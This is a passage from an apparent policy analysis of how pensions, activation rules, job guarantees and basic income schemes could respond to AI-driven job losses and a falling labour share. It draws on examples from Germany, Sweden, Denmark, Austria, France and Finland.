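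This would fill a gap, because the sustainability factor adjusts pensions when the number of contributors falls but not when pay grows more slowly than output. In that case pensions grow slowly too, so the fund stays in balance and no deficit forces politicians to act. Pensions could lag behind economic growth for a decade without the government deciding that they should.

A review would not oblige anyone to change anything, though. Germany already has a similar rule, which requires the government to propose measures if it expects the contribution rate to exceed 22% by 2031. The labour share often rises in a recession because profits fall faster than pay, so a threshold based on an average over several years would work better than one based on a single year's figure. The review should not depend on proof that AI caused the change, because economists could argue about that for years and the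 consequences for pensions are the same whatever the cause.

### Sweden's automatic brake

Sweden redesigned its state pension in the 1990s so that the contribution rate would never have to rise. The rate is 18.5% of pensionable income, of which 16 percentage points go into a "notional account". The pension agency records these contributions as if it had saved them, but uses the money to pay current pensioners. The recorded balance grows with average incomes. When a worker retires, the agency converts her balance into a monthly pension based on the life expectancy of people her age.

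Average incomes can hold up while the number of workers falls, so this rule alone would not keep the system solvent. The agency therefore calculates a balance ratio every year:

> balance ratio = (value of expected contributions + buffer funds) ÷ pensions owed

Expected contributions are valued at roughly 30 times one year's contributions, because about 30 years pass between paying a krona in and getting it back. If the ratio drops below one, a brake slows the growth of pensions and account balances until the system is back in balance.

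The brake first took effect after the financial crisis. The buffer funds lost about a fifth of their value in 2008, and the ratio fell below one. Pensions from the notional accounts fell by 3.0% in 2010 and 4.3% in 2011, rose in the next two years, then fell by another 2.7% in 2014. Politicians changed how the agency valued the buffer funds, to spread the cuts over more years, and reduced income tax for pensioners. A tax-financed guarantee pension, which depends on years of residence, gave some protection to people with very low pensions. As the system's finances recovered, pensions made up what they had lost.

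If Sweden permanently lost a tenth of its contributors and had no surplus to absorb the shock, pensions and account balances would eventually be nearly a tenth lower than otherwise, while the remaining workers would pay the same contribution rate. Germany would split the loss, with contributors and taxpayers bearing most of it and pensioners the rest. Sweden's system is therefore much better protected against insolvency than Germany's, but it protects pensioners less well against poverty. With AI, this could be a reasonable trade if the guarantee pension is high enough, because a rising contribution rate would make human workers even more expensive relative to software.

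The brake does not help when the labour share falls. If average incomes grow slowly, contributions and the pensions owed both grow slowly, so the ratio stays about the same. Swedish pensions would grow more slowly than output, just as German ones would.

### Saving for a pension as a hedge

If owners of capital receive most of the gains from AI, an obvious answer is to make future pensioners owners too. Sweden already invests the other 2.5 points of its contribution in funds that belong to individual workers. The German bill would introduce a compulsory funded pension on the Swedish model, though the government has not yet decided how to invest the money and pay it out. BMAS points out that Sweden took more than six years to introduce its scheme.

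Compulsory saving would reach people who have not saved voluntarily. In 2023, about 33% of German state pensioners aged 65 or over had an occupational pension, and about 32% had a supplementary private one. Low earners and employees of small firms are the least likely to have either, according to the Alterssicherungskommission.

A funded pension takes a long time to build up as a hedge against lower wages. *Pension Commission Presents Final Report*, an announcement from the research institute ZEW (2026), projects that it would add an average of €150 a month to a standard pensioner's income after 20 years of saving, and more than €770 after 45 years. Suppose AI leaves the standard wage-linked pension of €1,913 a month a tenth lower than it would otherwise have been and doubles the value of pension savings. Someone with 20 years of savings would lose €191 a month and gain €150. Someone with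 45 years of savings would lose the same amount and gain more than €770, but would not retire until the 2070s.

Savers may not gain at all, because a rising capital share doesn't necessarily mean a higher return on each euro saved. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, capital income grows by 23% because firms use 23% more capital. The return on existing capital stays the same, so savers who already own shares gain nothing extra. If the amount of capital cannot grow, its rental price rises by about 8% while wages fall by 9 to 10%, and savings work as a hedge against the lower wages. Savings would also help if a few AI companies earned exceptional profits, provided the pension fund had bought their shares before the price reflected those profits. Many of these companies are outside Europe, so a fund that invested mainly at home could miss them.

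Market risk remains, as the Swedish buffer funds showed. ZEW, one of whose researchers sat on the Pensions Commission, says the German pension level would stay above today's in the long term even with another crisis like the last major one. That may well be right for someone with decades of saving ahead, but it is less reassuring for someone who retires the year after a crash. The Commission recommends spreading investments widely across countries and taking less risk as people approach retirement. It advises against guaranteed returns, which force funds into investments that earn little.

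A pension funded from both wages and shares should still be safer than one that relies on either alone. If AI disappoints, technology shares may crash while jobs and wages hold up. If it succeeds, those shares may rise while jobs and wages fall. The mix protects less well against a general financial crisis, which can reduce employment and share prices at the same time.

The transition is expensive because one generation has to pay for current pensions while also saving for its own. If Germany diverted 2 of the 18.6 points into savings, the fund that pays current pensions would lose 10.8% of its contribution income, slightly more than if a tenth of contributors lost their jobs. The Commission therefore wants workers and employers to pay the new contribution on top of the existing one. It expects retirement incomes to improve noticeably only after 10 to 15 years. Taxpayers would fund a supplement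 for people who retire from 2032 with too few years of saving.

Several countries in central and eastern Europe funded private pension accounts by diverting contributions from the state system, and the resulting budget shortfalls became hard to sustain after 2008. Hungary moved most of its private accounts back into the state system from 2010, and Poland transferred about half of its private pension funds' assets to the state in 2014. A government under pressure from AI job losses might be tempted to do the same, just when the savings would be most useful as a hedge.

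A funded pension, like the pension it supplements, also depends on having worked. Workers buy their shares with a percentage of their wages, so a graduate who never finds a job acquires none. To have a stake in the profits from AI, that graduate would need something that does not depend on a work record, such as a public wealth fund.

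## The duty to seek work

The German graduate who never finds a first job has few rights under social insurance, and to draw means-tested support he has to apply for jobs and accept suitable offers. The authorities can cut his benefit if he doesn't. Activation combines these demands with help in finding work. Governments that want to save money commonly shorten benefits and check claimants more closely, according to the OECD's *Unemployment, sickness and disability benefits*, and some make payment depend on job search or reskilling.

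Debates about activation often merge three claims that support quite different rules.

| Claim | Rule it supports | Clerk with 20 years of contributions | Graduate who never found a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits should be earned by past work | Social insurance | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
| People on benefits should look for work now | Activation | Must search | Must search |
| Society owes people a job | Job guarantee | Gets an offer | Gets an offer |

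A person can accept one of these and reject the others. The clerk might argue that her contributions have paid for her benefit, so she has no duty to look for work. The preamble to the French constitution of 1946, which the deputy Viry (2025) quotes in his bill for a job guarantee, states both a duty to work and a right to obtain a job. European states enforce the duty much more than the right.

### The reciprocity argument

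The usual defence of a duty to seek work appeals to fairness towards the people who pay:

1. Benefits come out of what other people produce.
2. Anyone who takes a share of that should contribute in return, if she can.
3. For a healthy adult of working age, contributing means paid work.
4. A claimant who looks for suitable paid work can find it.
5. So the state may require her to look, and may cut her benefit if she refuses.

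Premise 4 fails when there are too few suitable jobs. Suppose 100 claimants compete for 20 vacancies that employers would fill anyway. A claimant who searches harder may get a job that would have gone to somebody else. If all 100 search harder, 80 are still out of work, and their applications have taken up their time without benefiting anyone.

The duty to contribute survives this, but the state must then either accept another kind of contribution, such as caring for a parent, or offer a job itself. AI could also weaken premise 1. If machines produced most of the country's output, profits would largely fund benefits, and shareholders don't have to look for work to receive dividends.

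Requiring people to seek or accept work in return for benefits weakens their bargaining power, even when there are plenty of jobs. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief by the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, points out that a worker's bargaining power depends on what happens if she walks away. If she loses her benefit by refusing a job, employers can offer her less. Strict conditions could therefore make things worse if people keep working but labour's share of income falls.

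Kasy and Lehner also argue that a condition can never make a claimant better off, because she was free to look for work without it. This assumes that people judge their own interests well, which may not be true of someone discouraged by fifty rejections. Their argument also leaves out the taxpayer, whose interests the reciprocity argument was meant to protect.

### Denmark's bargain

Denmark's labour market model, called flexicurity, combines flexibility with security. *Flexicurity*, a guide from the Danish labour market agency STAR, describes its three parts. Employers can dismiss people fairly easily. Members of an unemployment insurance fund can draw benefit for two years, at up to 90% of former earnings for the lower-paid, while non-members get a smaller means-tested payment. Active labour market policy helps unemployed people look for work or train, and requires them to do so.

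Easy dismissal, generous unemployment benefits, and compulsory job search and training each make the others easier to sustain. Firms hire more readily because they can reverse a mistake, and workers tolerate the risk of dismissal because the benefits are generous. The search and training requirements are meant to stop people from staying on benefits for long.

The balance has shifted towards the employer over the past thirty years. Larsen (2026), in *The "Danish model"*, describes how a benefit that once had no time limit was limited to seven years after a 1994 reform, then to five, four and, under a 2010 reform, two. Policy also moved from training towards quick placement in a firm.

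Denmark still spends a lot on activation. It spent 1.21% of GDP on active measures in 2021, compared with 0.27% in Germany, according to IZ Bratislava's *ALMP expenditures vs. unemployment*. The OECD average was 0.41% in 2023, with only 0.1% of GDP going to training, according to *Time to activate labour market policies* (2025), a brief from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD. Including unemployment benefits, Denmark spent 2.15% of GDP in 2024, according to Páleník's *Public expenditure on labour market policies as % of GDP*.

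But the Danish government is now cutting its help for jobseekers. A reform that takes effect in stages from 2026 abolishes the job centres and lets municipalities organise employment services as they like. The employment ministry's *Økonomiske konsekvenser ved Aftale om reform af beskæftigelsesindsatsen* (2025) puts the long-run saving at 2.7 billion kroner a year, about half of it from guidance, upskilling and similar programmes. Larsen puts the cut at roughly a quarter of the budget and worries about what will happen if unemployment rises. A separate reform has introduced a "work duty" of up to 37 hours a week, mainly for immigrants without nine years' residence and two and a half years' full-time work in the past ten.

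Denmark's system seems to get people back to work quickly. In 2023, 42% of the country's unemployed had a job by the following quarter, the highest share in the EU, according to the City of Copenhagen's memo *Korrelation mellem udgifter til og resultater af beskæftigelsesindsatsen* (2025). Easy hiring and firing probably explains part of this figure, since it creates many short spells of unemployment. The city's councillors had asked whether countries that spend more on activation get better results, but officials could find no study that answered the question.

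Flexicurity therefore works well when displacement is temporary. It depends on firms hiring as readily as they fire, but Danish firms that adopted AI have mostly adjusted by hiring less. If vacancies did not recover, Danish workers would still be easy to dismiss, and their unemployment insurance would end after two years.

### Which programmes help

Batut, Daviot and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation d'impact et analyse coût-bénéfices de la seconde vague*, review the research on active programmes and find that they generally raise employment, but only modestly. Job-search help and subsidised jobs often work. Direct job creation in the public sector has sometimes reduced participants' later chances of employment. Women and the long-term unemployed tend to gain most.

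These gains can overstate a programme's benefit to the country, because a coached jobseeker may take a job that would otherwise have gone to someone without a coach. This matters most when vacancies are scarce, which is when governments are most likely to expand such schemes.

Training has a less certain record than job-search help. Batut and colleagues note from American research that it can work well when it prepares people for a particular industry. Low enrolment is a separate problem that is fairly cheap to reduce. In Austria, an information campaign designed by Lehner raised enrolment in training by 20%, according to UKRI's *Helping long-term unemployed people back into work*, but higher enrolment does not necessarily mean that more people find jobs.

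Nearly all of this research predates today's AI, so it can't show how well retraining works when the next occupation may shrink too. Suppose the clerk gives up €20,000 of income to train for a year, and her new job pays €4,000 a year more than she could otherwise have earned. She breaks even after five years. If software takes over the new job after three, she has lost €8,000. The risk is smaller if the course is short, an employer has promised her a job, or the state pays her a living allowance while she trains. It makes little sense to require her to take this risk as a condition of benefit and leave her to bear the loss.

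### Are jobless adults like pensioners?

In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, the American policy analyst Matt Bruenig (2026) thinks none of this calls for new ideas. He observes that capitalist economies pay people for working or for owning capital, but a few people own most of the capital, and at any moment a large part of the population can't work. Welfare states already deal with this by taxing people who have income to pay people who don't.

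AI would make more people jobless, at least for a time, but Americans already move from employment into joblessness over 60 million times a year. Generous unemployment benefits, child allowances, and free education and health care would protect jobless people whatever the cause of their joblessness. A technology that makes a country richer should make these benefits and services easier to afford. Bruenig's list also includes higher taxes and more social ownership of capital, so he does not assume that wages will keep paying for everything.

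Children will work later, most pensioners worked earlier, and sick people can't work, but none of this applies to a healthy, unemployed 35-year-old. Taxpayers may willingly support the other groups because they expect to be old or ill themselves one day, but still object to supporting her.

This reply is strong while there are jobs she could do. When there are none, she can't work through no fault of her own, so the reason for exempting the sick applies to her as well. In practice, while some vacancies remain, no official can establish that a particular woman would never have found a job, the way a doctor can confirm that someone has a bad back. A government could instead relax the duty for whole occupations or regions when vacancies there fall below a set level.

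Bruenig also cites a poll in which 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17% preferred direct income support. He takes this as a sign of an impoverished policy debate. But people may want things from a job that even a generous benefit does not provide.

### What work provides besides pay

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, finds considerable support for that view. Between 85% and 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. Losing a job also harms people more than the lost income explains. After plant closures in Denmark, mortality among displaced workers was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher twenty years later, despite the country's welfare system.

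The social psychologist Marie Jahoda listed five things that work provides besides a wage: a structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a purpose shared with others. A rival theory holds that unemployment hurts mainly because people without money can't plan their lives. An Australian study that tested both theories found that financial strain mattered most. Status, structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact did not.

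Yet most retirees are satisfied with their lives, so people can live well without a job. Choice seems to explain much of the difference between retirees and the unemployed, because the 20–30% of retirees who feel that they were forced out fare more like the unemployed. Social expectations matter too, since unemployed people can become happier when they reach pension age and are no longer expected to have a job, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. A duty to seek work that people have no chance of fulfilling could therefore add to the harm of unemployment.

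### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Jahoda had seen that harm in Marienthal, an Austrian factory village where she and her colleagues studied mass unemployment in the early 1930s. In October 2020 the regional employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The pilot ran until April 2024 on a budget of €7.4 million, or €29,841 per participant per year (Lehner 2023), enough for around 70 participants at a time.

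Participants spent about eight weeks in preparatory training. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a social enterprise, which paid at least the collectively agreed minimum wage. Its workers planted a public food garden, repaired used furniture and ran animal therapy for children. Almost everyone accepted a job. INET Oxford, the research institute that published the evaluation, stressed in a briefing that anyone could refuse one and keep the full unemployment benefit.

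Kasy and Lehner (2022), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, made three comparisons. They matched participants in pairs and randomly chose who in each pair would start first, so that those still waiting showed what would have happened without a job. They compared the municipality with a weighted mix of similar towns to see whether the scheme harmed other residents. They also compared participants with similar unemployed people in other towns, which was a useful check because people on the waiting list had already begun to feel better in anticipation of a job.

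Participants in the job guarantee had more income and security, and they reported large improvements in the structure of their days, social contact, shared purpose and recognition. Their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the municipality almost disappeared, with no rise in short-term unemployment. Part of the gain in employment came from unsubsidised jobs and self-employment. People who had recently lost a job left unemployment faster than people in the comparison towns, so they were not waiting for a guaranteed job.

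INET Oxford's briefing described the net cost as zero, because a year of unemployment cost the state about €30,000 per person anyway. A later estimate in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's brief put the cost at about €220 per participant per month, after subtracting savings on benefits, sales revenue and extra tax. The scheme raised participants' income by €153 a month, so a cash payment could have delivered the same income for about €67 less. The extra €67 seems a low price for the other improvements, but a pilot this small can't show how a national scheme would affect wages and other employers.

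### France's zero long-term unemployment areas

France has gone further: since 2016, "employment-purpose enterprises" in selected areas have hired people who have been out of work for at least a year and volunteer to join. The enterprises offer an open-ended contract at the minimum wage, for as many hours as the person wants, and must choose activities that don't compete with local firms. More than 4,000 people now work for them in 85 areas. A law of 30 November 2026 makes the scheme permanent from January, according to Le Média Social's *Territoires zéro chômeur* (2026).

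Batut and colleagues compared participants with similar people in similar areas outside the scheme. Over two years, participation raised the employment rate by 74 percentage points on average. The effect is so large partly because the scheme hires people who would otherwise have had little chance of a job. Average monthly income rose from about €700 to €1,500. They found no significant effect on other residents.

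The jobs do not pay for themselves through savings on benefits, although the founders had promised they would. According to the official evaluation, *Vers une garantie d'emploi* (Haut-Commissariat à la stratégie et au plan, 2025), a full-time post costs the state and the local authority €26,600 a year, plus a start-up grant of €6,200. Lower benefits and extra revenue reduce the annual cost to between €11,300 and €13,700. The net cost is several times the Austrian figure, partly because the French participants had been living on so little that the state saved less by employing them. A million such jobs would cost €11–14 billion a year before start-up grants.

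Few participants move on to ordinary jobs, so the evaluation recommends the scheme as a last resort, for instance for people near retirement. A displaced 58-year-old might welcome a place on it, but it would be a poor start for a graduate.

The French scheme does not yet guarantee a job. Under the Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à exercer l'accès à l'emploi* (2026), the text that became law, the state funds jobs only within each year's budget, and candidates must have looked for work first. The government's draft budget for 2027 provides €63 million, which the scheme's association calls a 20% cut that could eliminate 1,200 jobs, according to Mediatico's *Victoire pour Territoires zéro chômeur* (2026). The labour minister has promised to fund the state's share of all existing jobs. But the départements, which share the cost, may withdraw with a year's notice, and he has refused to cover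 their share if they do.

### If machines could do the work better

The French enterprises earn less than €5,000 a year per full-time post, so the benefit to participants doesn't depend on what their work sells for. There were already cheaper ways to grow lettuce than in a village food garden. Even if a machine could do the same work faster, the jobs would still get people out of the house and give them regular activity.

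Recognition and purpose are less secure, because they depend on someone needing the work. One Marienthal participant documents the history of the site with the local museum. AI could already do much of the cataloguing, and she might find the job less satisfying if she knew the museum had chosen not to use it for her sake. Chan and colleagues report that older volunteers gain more from their work when they feel appreciated. Jobs in which a person's company is part of the service, such as the animal therapy, would probably keep their value longest.

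Many citizens of the Gulf states have held secure public jobs with light workloads and reported high satisfaction. This is only a partial test, because those jobs also paid better than private ones and oil revenue supported them.

Participation in Marienthal was voluntary, so the results do not support compulsory schemes like Denmark's 37-hour work duty. The case for compulsion would be weaker still if machines could do the work better. It rests on reciprocity, the principle that claimants should contribute something to the people who support them, and hours spent on a task that software would do better at almost no cost contribute very little. People should therefore be able to refuse a guaranteed job of that kind without losing their income.

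## Minimum income and basic income

People can afford to refuse a guaranteed job only if they have another income. A government could provide one by dropping the duty to seek work from today's minimum income but keeping the means test, by making the test less strict, or by paying everyone the same amount without conditions.

### Four kinds of cash guarantee

Means-tested minimum income tops up a household's own resources to a fixed level. Under a negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman popularised in the 1960s, the tax office pays people who earn less than a threshold and taxes people who earn more. A basic income goes to every individual, rich or poor, and the state recovers the cost through taxes. A dividend gives everyone an equal share of some public revenue, such as the return on a state investment fund, so the amount changes from year to year.

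Suppose the German graduate lives alone and pays €437 a month for rent and heating. Minimum income covers this and adds the standard rate of €563, so he receives €1,000 a month. The table compares this with a negative income tax that guarantees €1,000 and shrinks by 50 cents for each euro he earns, a basic income of €1,000 with a 50% tax on all earnings, and a dividend of €180 that falls to €144 in a bad year. The table leaves out all other taxes and benefits.

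| Monthly earnings | Income with means-tested minimum income | With a negative income tax | With a basic income | With only a dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €180 or €144 |
| €500 | €1,180 (benefit €680) | €1,250 (payment €750) | €1,250 (payment €1,000, tax €250) | €680 or €644 |
| €1,000 | €1,328 (benefit €328) | €1,500 (payment €500) | €1,500 (payment €1,000, tax €500) | €1,180 or €1,144 |
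| €2,000 | €2,000 (no benefit) | €2,000 (no payment) | €2,000 (payment €1,000, tax €1,000) | €2,180 or €2,144 |

The means-tested column uses the earnings allowances Germany set in 2023. The graduate keeps the first €100 he earns, 20% of earnings between €100 and €520, 30% up to €1,000, 10% up to €1,200 and nothing beyond that until his benefit runs out. The withdrawal rate, the share of each extra euro he loses through a lower benefit, is between 70% and 100% on everything above the first €100. At the 2026 minimum wage of €13.90, he works about 72 hours to earn €1,000 and ends up €328 better off, or €4.56 an hour.

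A lower withdrawal rate would reward him more for working, but it would also extend the benefit to people who earn more:

> earnings at which the payment ends = guaranteed amount ÷ withdrawal rate

With a guarantee of €1,000, payments end when other income reaches €2,000 if the withdrawal rate is 50%, and about €3,330 if it is 30%. No government can combine a high guarantee, a low withdrawal rate and a small budget, whichever form of cash guarantee it chooses.

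A negative income tax and a basic income can leave a person with the same income. A basic income arrives every month regardless of earnings, whereas a negative income tax requires the tax office to know what the person is earning. A freelance translator whose orders stop in March needs money before the office processes her tax return the following year.

The difference would be bigger for couples. Minimum income depends on the household, so the office clerk may get nothing because her husband works. If neither has an income, each receives a standard rate of €506 instead of a single person's €563, on the assumption that two people live more cheaply together. A basic income pays each of them the full amount, which gives the clerk money of her own but makes the scheme more expensive.

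### People who do not claim

Means-tested benefits also fail to reach many of the people entitled to them. In 2013 the IAB research institute estimated that between 34% and 43% of German households entitled to minimum income did not claim it. The research institute DIW later put the figure at about 60% for the equivalent benefit in old age. Some people don't know that they qualify, and others are ashamed or find the forms too difficult.

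Small entitlements are especially likely to go unclaimed. Someone who earns €1,200 would have to disclose her savings, rent and payslips for a benefit of €148. AI could put more people in this position if it reduced their hours or pay without eliminating their jobs. A basic income avoids the problem because nobody has to prove need, though the state still needs everyone's bank details. Automatic payment of means-tested benefits would also help, but tax, housing and benefit offices would have to share their data.

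### Finland's trial

Finland tested an unconditional payment on unemployed people in 2017 and 2018. Kela, the national social insurance institution, randomly chose 2,000 people aged 25 to 58 who were receiving its basic unemployment benefits and required them to take part. They received €560 a month tax-free, about as much as the basic benefit after tax, and kept it if they found a job. Kela compared them with roughly 173,000 other recipients who stayed on the ordinary benefits.

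In the first year, the trial had practically no effect on employment. Both groups averaged about 49 days of work. Between November 2017 and October 2018, participants worked an average of 78 days, six more than the comparison group. But in January 2018 the government introduced an "activation model" that cut the benefits of unemployed people who did not work or train enough. It applied to a larger share of the comparison group than of the participants, so the six-day difference can't be attributed to the basic income alone.

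The first-year result is more informative. The economists Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen calculated that the trial reduced the share of a full-time wage lost to taxes and lower benefits by 23 percentage points. If these losses were the main thing keeping participants out of work, a cut this large should have visibly raised employment. Many had been unemployed for a long time and probably faced other obstacles, such as poor health or outdated skills. Ending the duty to seek work did not make them work less either. Participation in employment services remained high, partly because parents could still get more money by also claiming ordinary benefits.

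Participants rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group, and reported less mental strain and more trust in other people. However, the survey took place near the end of the trial, no survey was done before the trial, and only 31% of participants and 20% of the comparison group answered. If contented participants were more likely to answer, the true difference is smaller.

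### Germany's pilot

The German pilot paid more than twice as much to people who mostly had jobs. Mein Grundeinkommen, an association that campaigns for basic income, financed it from donations and worked with researchers at DIW and other institutes. From June 2021, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years on top of their other income, while about 1,580 people in a comparison group did not. Everyone in both groups was between 21 and 40, lived alone and had a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month at the start.

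The results, published in April 2025, showed that recipients and the comparison group both worked about 40 hours a week on average, contrary to the common prediction that people would stop working. Recipients changed jobs more often, reported greater life satisfaction and saved around a third of the money. With only 122 recipients, a reduction of an hour or so a week would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

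The participants also had good reason to keep their jobs. A 30-year-old who knows the payments will stop in three years would take a risk by giving up her career. A permanent income might lead her to train longer, have children earlier or work part-time. The Finnish payments lasted only two years, so that trial has the same limitation.

Neither trial tested the taxes that would fund a national scheme. A German participant with an income of €2,500 a month gained the full €1,200. If a 40% tax on everyone's income funded the payment, she would pay €1,000 in tax, so she would gain only €200 and keep less of what she earned from an extra hour's work. Trials with a few thousand recipients are also too small to affect wages, rents or what people expect of each other. If everyone received the payment, cleaning firms might have to raise wages to attract staff, and landlords in crowded cities might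 raise rents.

Both trials took place while there were jobs to find. The Finnish trial suggests that unconditional money neither gets long-term unemployed people into work nor makes them give up on it. It can't show how people would live on the payment if there were no work for them, or whether taxpayers would support it for decades.

### €1,200 a month for everyone in Germany

Germany has about 83.5 million residents, and its GDP was about €4.47 trillion in 2025. Paying each resident €1,200 a month would cost

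> 83.5 million × €1,200 × 12 = €1,202 billion a year, or 27% of GDP

That is about the same share of GDP as EU countries spend on all social protection. Paying children half the adult amount would reduce the cost to about €1,100 billion, or 25% of GDP.

A basic income of this size could replace minimum income, child benefit, housing benefit and student grants, which together cost roughly €130 billion a year. The state would still have to fund about €1,070 billion, or 24% of GDP. It could save more by subtracting the basic income from pensions, but pensioners earned their pension rights through contributions, and the German constitution protects those rights as property.

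Most of the money would return to the people who paid it. German households earn roughly €3 trillion a year from work and capital before taxes and benefits, or about €3,000 a month per resident. The table shows four people whose incomes average this amount. A 40% tax on their incomes raises exactly enough to pay each of them €1,200 a month.

| Monthly income before the scheme | Basic income | Tax at 40% | Net gain or loss |
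|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €1,200 | €0 | +€1,200 |
| €1,500 | €1,200 | €600 | +€600 |
| €3,000 | €1,200 | €1,200 | €0 |
| €7,500 | €1,200 | €3,000 | −€1,800 |

The state pays out €4,800, but only €1,800 moves from one person to another. If incomes across Germany were distributed like this, net transfers would be about 10% of GDP. Supporters of basic income often quote a net figure like this, and opponents quote the gross one. Both are correct, but the net figure measures redistribution, while the gross figure determines how high tax rates have to be.

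The tax rates are the bigger obstacle. After savings on existing benefits, the basic income would need a tax of about 36% on all household income. Taxes and contributions already take 36% of labour income in Germany, so the total would be about 72%. Workers would get €1,200 back, but they would keep little of any extra pay. If household income fell by a tenth because people worked less or declared less of their income, the new tax would have to rise to about 40%.

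### Who loses when the budget stays the same

A government could avoid higher spending by giving everyone an equal share of what it already spends on benefits. The OECD simulated this for Finland, France, Italy and Britain in its 2017 brief *Basic Income as a Policy Option*. The simulation abolished most cash benefits for people below pension age, along with the main tax-free allowances, and used the money to pay a basic income.

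The resulting payments were far below the poverty line. An adult would have received €527 a month in Finland, €456 in France, £230 in Britain and €158 in Italy. The payments are this low because the same budget is shared among many more people. If 20 people out of 100 each receive €1,000, dividing that €20,000 among all 100 gives everyone €200. The 20 original recipients lose €800 each, and some of the 80 who gain didn't need the money.

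People who relied on existing benefits tended to lose, particularly those with large entitlements, such as early retirees and some unemployed people and parents. The flat payment tended to help people the old system had missed, such as someone without an income whose partner earned too much for the household to pass a means test. For people with jobs, losing the tax-free allowance offset part of the payment. The reform therefore lifted some people out of poverty and pushed others into it, and in most of the four countries more fell into poverty than escaped it.

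The finding applies to a basic income that replaces benefits without additional taxes. A more expensive scheme would leave fewer people worse off, but even €1,200 would be less than some people can receive now. A single person in Munich with a rent of €900 can receive €1,463 in minimum income and rent support, and the clerk's unemployment benefit is €1,286. To protect these people, a government would have to keep housing support and unemployment insurance alongside the basic income, and would then save less than €130 billion.

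### The German debate

In March 2026 Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, from the conservative CDU, said that an unconditional basic income could be part of the solution to the labour-market upheaval AI would cause. By October he had decided to stop using the term because it was too loaded, but he told the newspaper Tagesspiegel that he would still look closely at the concept, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He expected AI to create more jobs in the long run, though different ones, but would not guarantee that companies growing with AI would keep hiring. He named no amount, conditions or starting date for a payment.

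In the same interview he suggested taxing AI revenue to fund retraining, but he backed away from the proposal that day, as Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*. Much of the immediate reaction was about the tax. The experts Kipper (2026) interviewed for *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* warned that it would harm smaller firms and German competitiveness. DIW president Marcel Fratzscher called for more state control, according to ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026). Neither response settles whether people should receive a basic income.

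On 2 November, a journalist at the government's digital summit asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether AI made a basic income necessary. Merz replied that he had always been somewhat cautious about the idea and saw its many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germany would have to think about many of these issues in the coming years. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) presented this as a hint of sympathy, since the CDU's usual answer is a clear no. However, Merz did not endorse a basic income or promise to examine any particular scheme.

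Advocates of basic income saw an opening in Merz's remarks. In *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income*, an article for the Basic Income Earth Network, Mureithi (2026) describes Merz as accepting that basic income deserves serious consideration, which overstates what he said. Mureithi argues that a basic income should share the wealth AI creates as well as compensate people who lose their jobs. He also agrees with Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen that people should have a secure income before a labour market crisis begins.

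On 30 June, the day before a stricter minimum-income scheme replaced the previous one, the employers' federation BDA called for consistent use of sanctions, according to *Arbeitgeberverband fordert konsequente Sanktionen bei neuer Grundsicherung* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with an unconditional payment. In 2018 Reiner Hoffmann, then head of the trade union federation DGB, rejected basic income as a payoff for people whom employers no longer wanted, and argued for decent jobs instead. Among economists, the finance ministry's academic advisers opposed basic income in 2021, largely because of its cost and its effect on the incentive to work.

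Andrea Nahles, the head of the federal employment agency, expects AI to eliminate 800,000 German jobs within 15 years and create a similar number, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nahles* (2026). Her forecast closely matches the IAB's projection, which assumed fairly modest productivity gains. If she is right, job displacement in Germany will be temporary, the case in which a basic income is least useful.

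### Basic income in the three cases

Suppose 5% of Germany's roughly 46 million workers lose their jobs and each needs a year to find another. Paying these 2.3 million people €1,200 a month would cost €33 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. Paying everyone in Germany the same amount would cost 36 times as much, and a clerk who lost their job would still need unemployment insurance to avoid a larger fall in income. It would be cheaper than a universal payment to let graduates qualify for unemployment insurance, count less of a partner's income in means tests and pay minimum income automatically.

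Herrmann has a point about timing, because a government can't build a new payment system in the middle of a crisis. But it can prepare without paying everyone in advance. A state could start by linking every resident's tax number to a bank account, and use the system for child benefit or energy rebates until it needed a larger programme.

If most people keep their jobs but labour's share of income falls, the case for paying everyone is stronger, because nearly everyone would miss out on the gains from AI, including people who would never qualify for means-tested support. A regular payment would also let workers turn down bad offers, which could push wages up. But a basic income funded from wages would mostly take money from workers and give it back to them, so the source of funding matters a great deal.

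Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, show why with a simple account of household income:

> disposable income = wages after tax + capital income after tax + income from AI services after tax + flat payment

The flat payment is the same for everyone, so any change in the gap in euros between two people comes from the taxes that fund it. In the four-person example, the richest person starts €7,500 ahead of the poorest, and a 40% tax on all income reduces the gap to €4,500. If most of the gap came from dividends and profits, a tax on wages alone would leave most of it in place.

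Growiec and colleagues apply their framework to three stages of AI. In the first, AI is a tool that people use, and workers keep a substantial share of income. In the second, AI can do some essential tasks alone, but others still require people. In the third, AI can do all essential tasks, and the scarce resource is the physical capital it runs on, such as computers and robots. The owners of this capital would eventually receive nearly all income, so only a policy that reached them could reduce inequality for long. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour either giving everyone a stake in capital or paying a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. Their framework supports taxing capital, but it can't be used to estimate how large a payment a government could afford, because it leaves out how people and firms would respond to the taxes.

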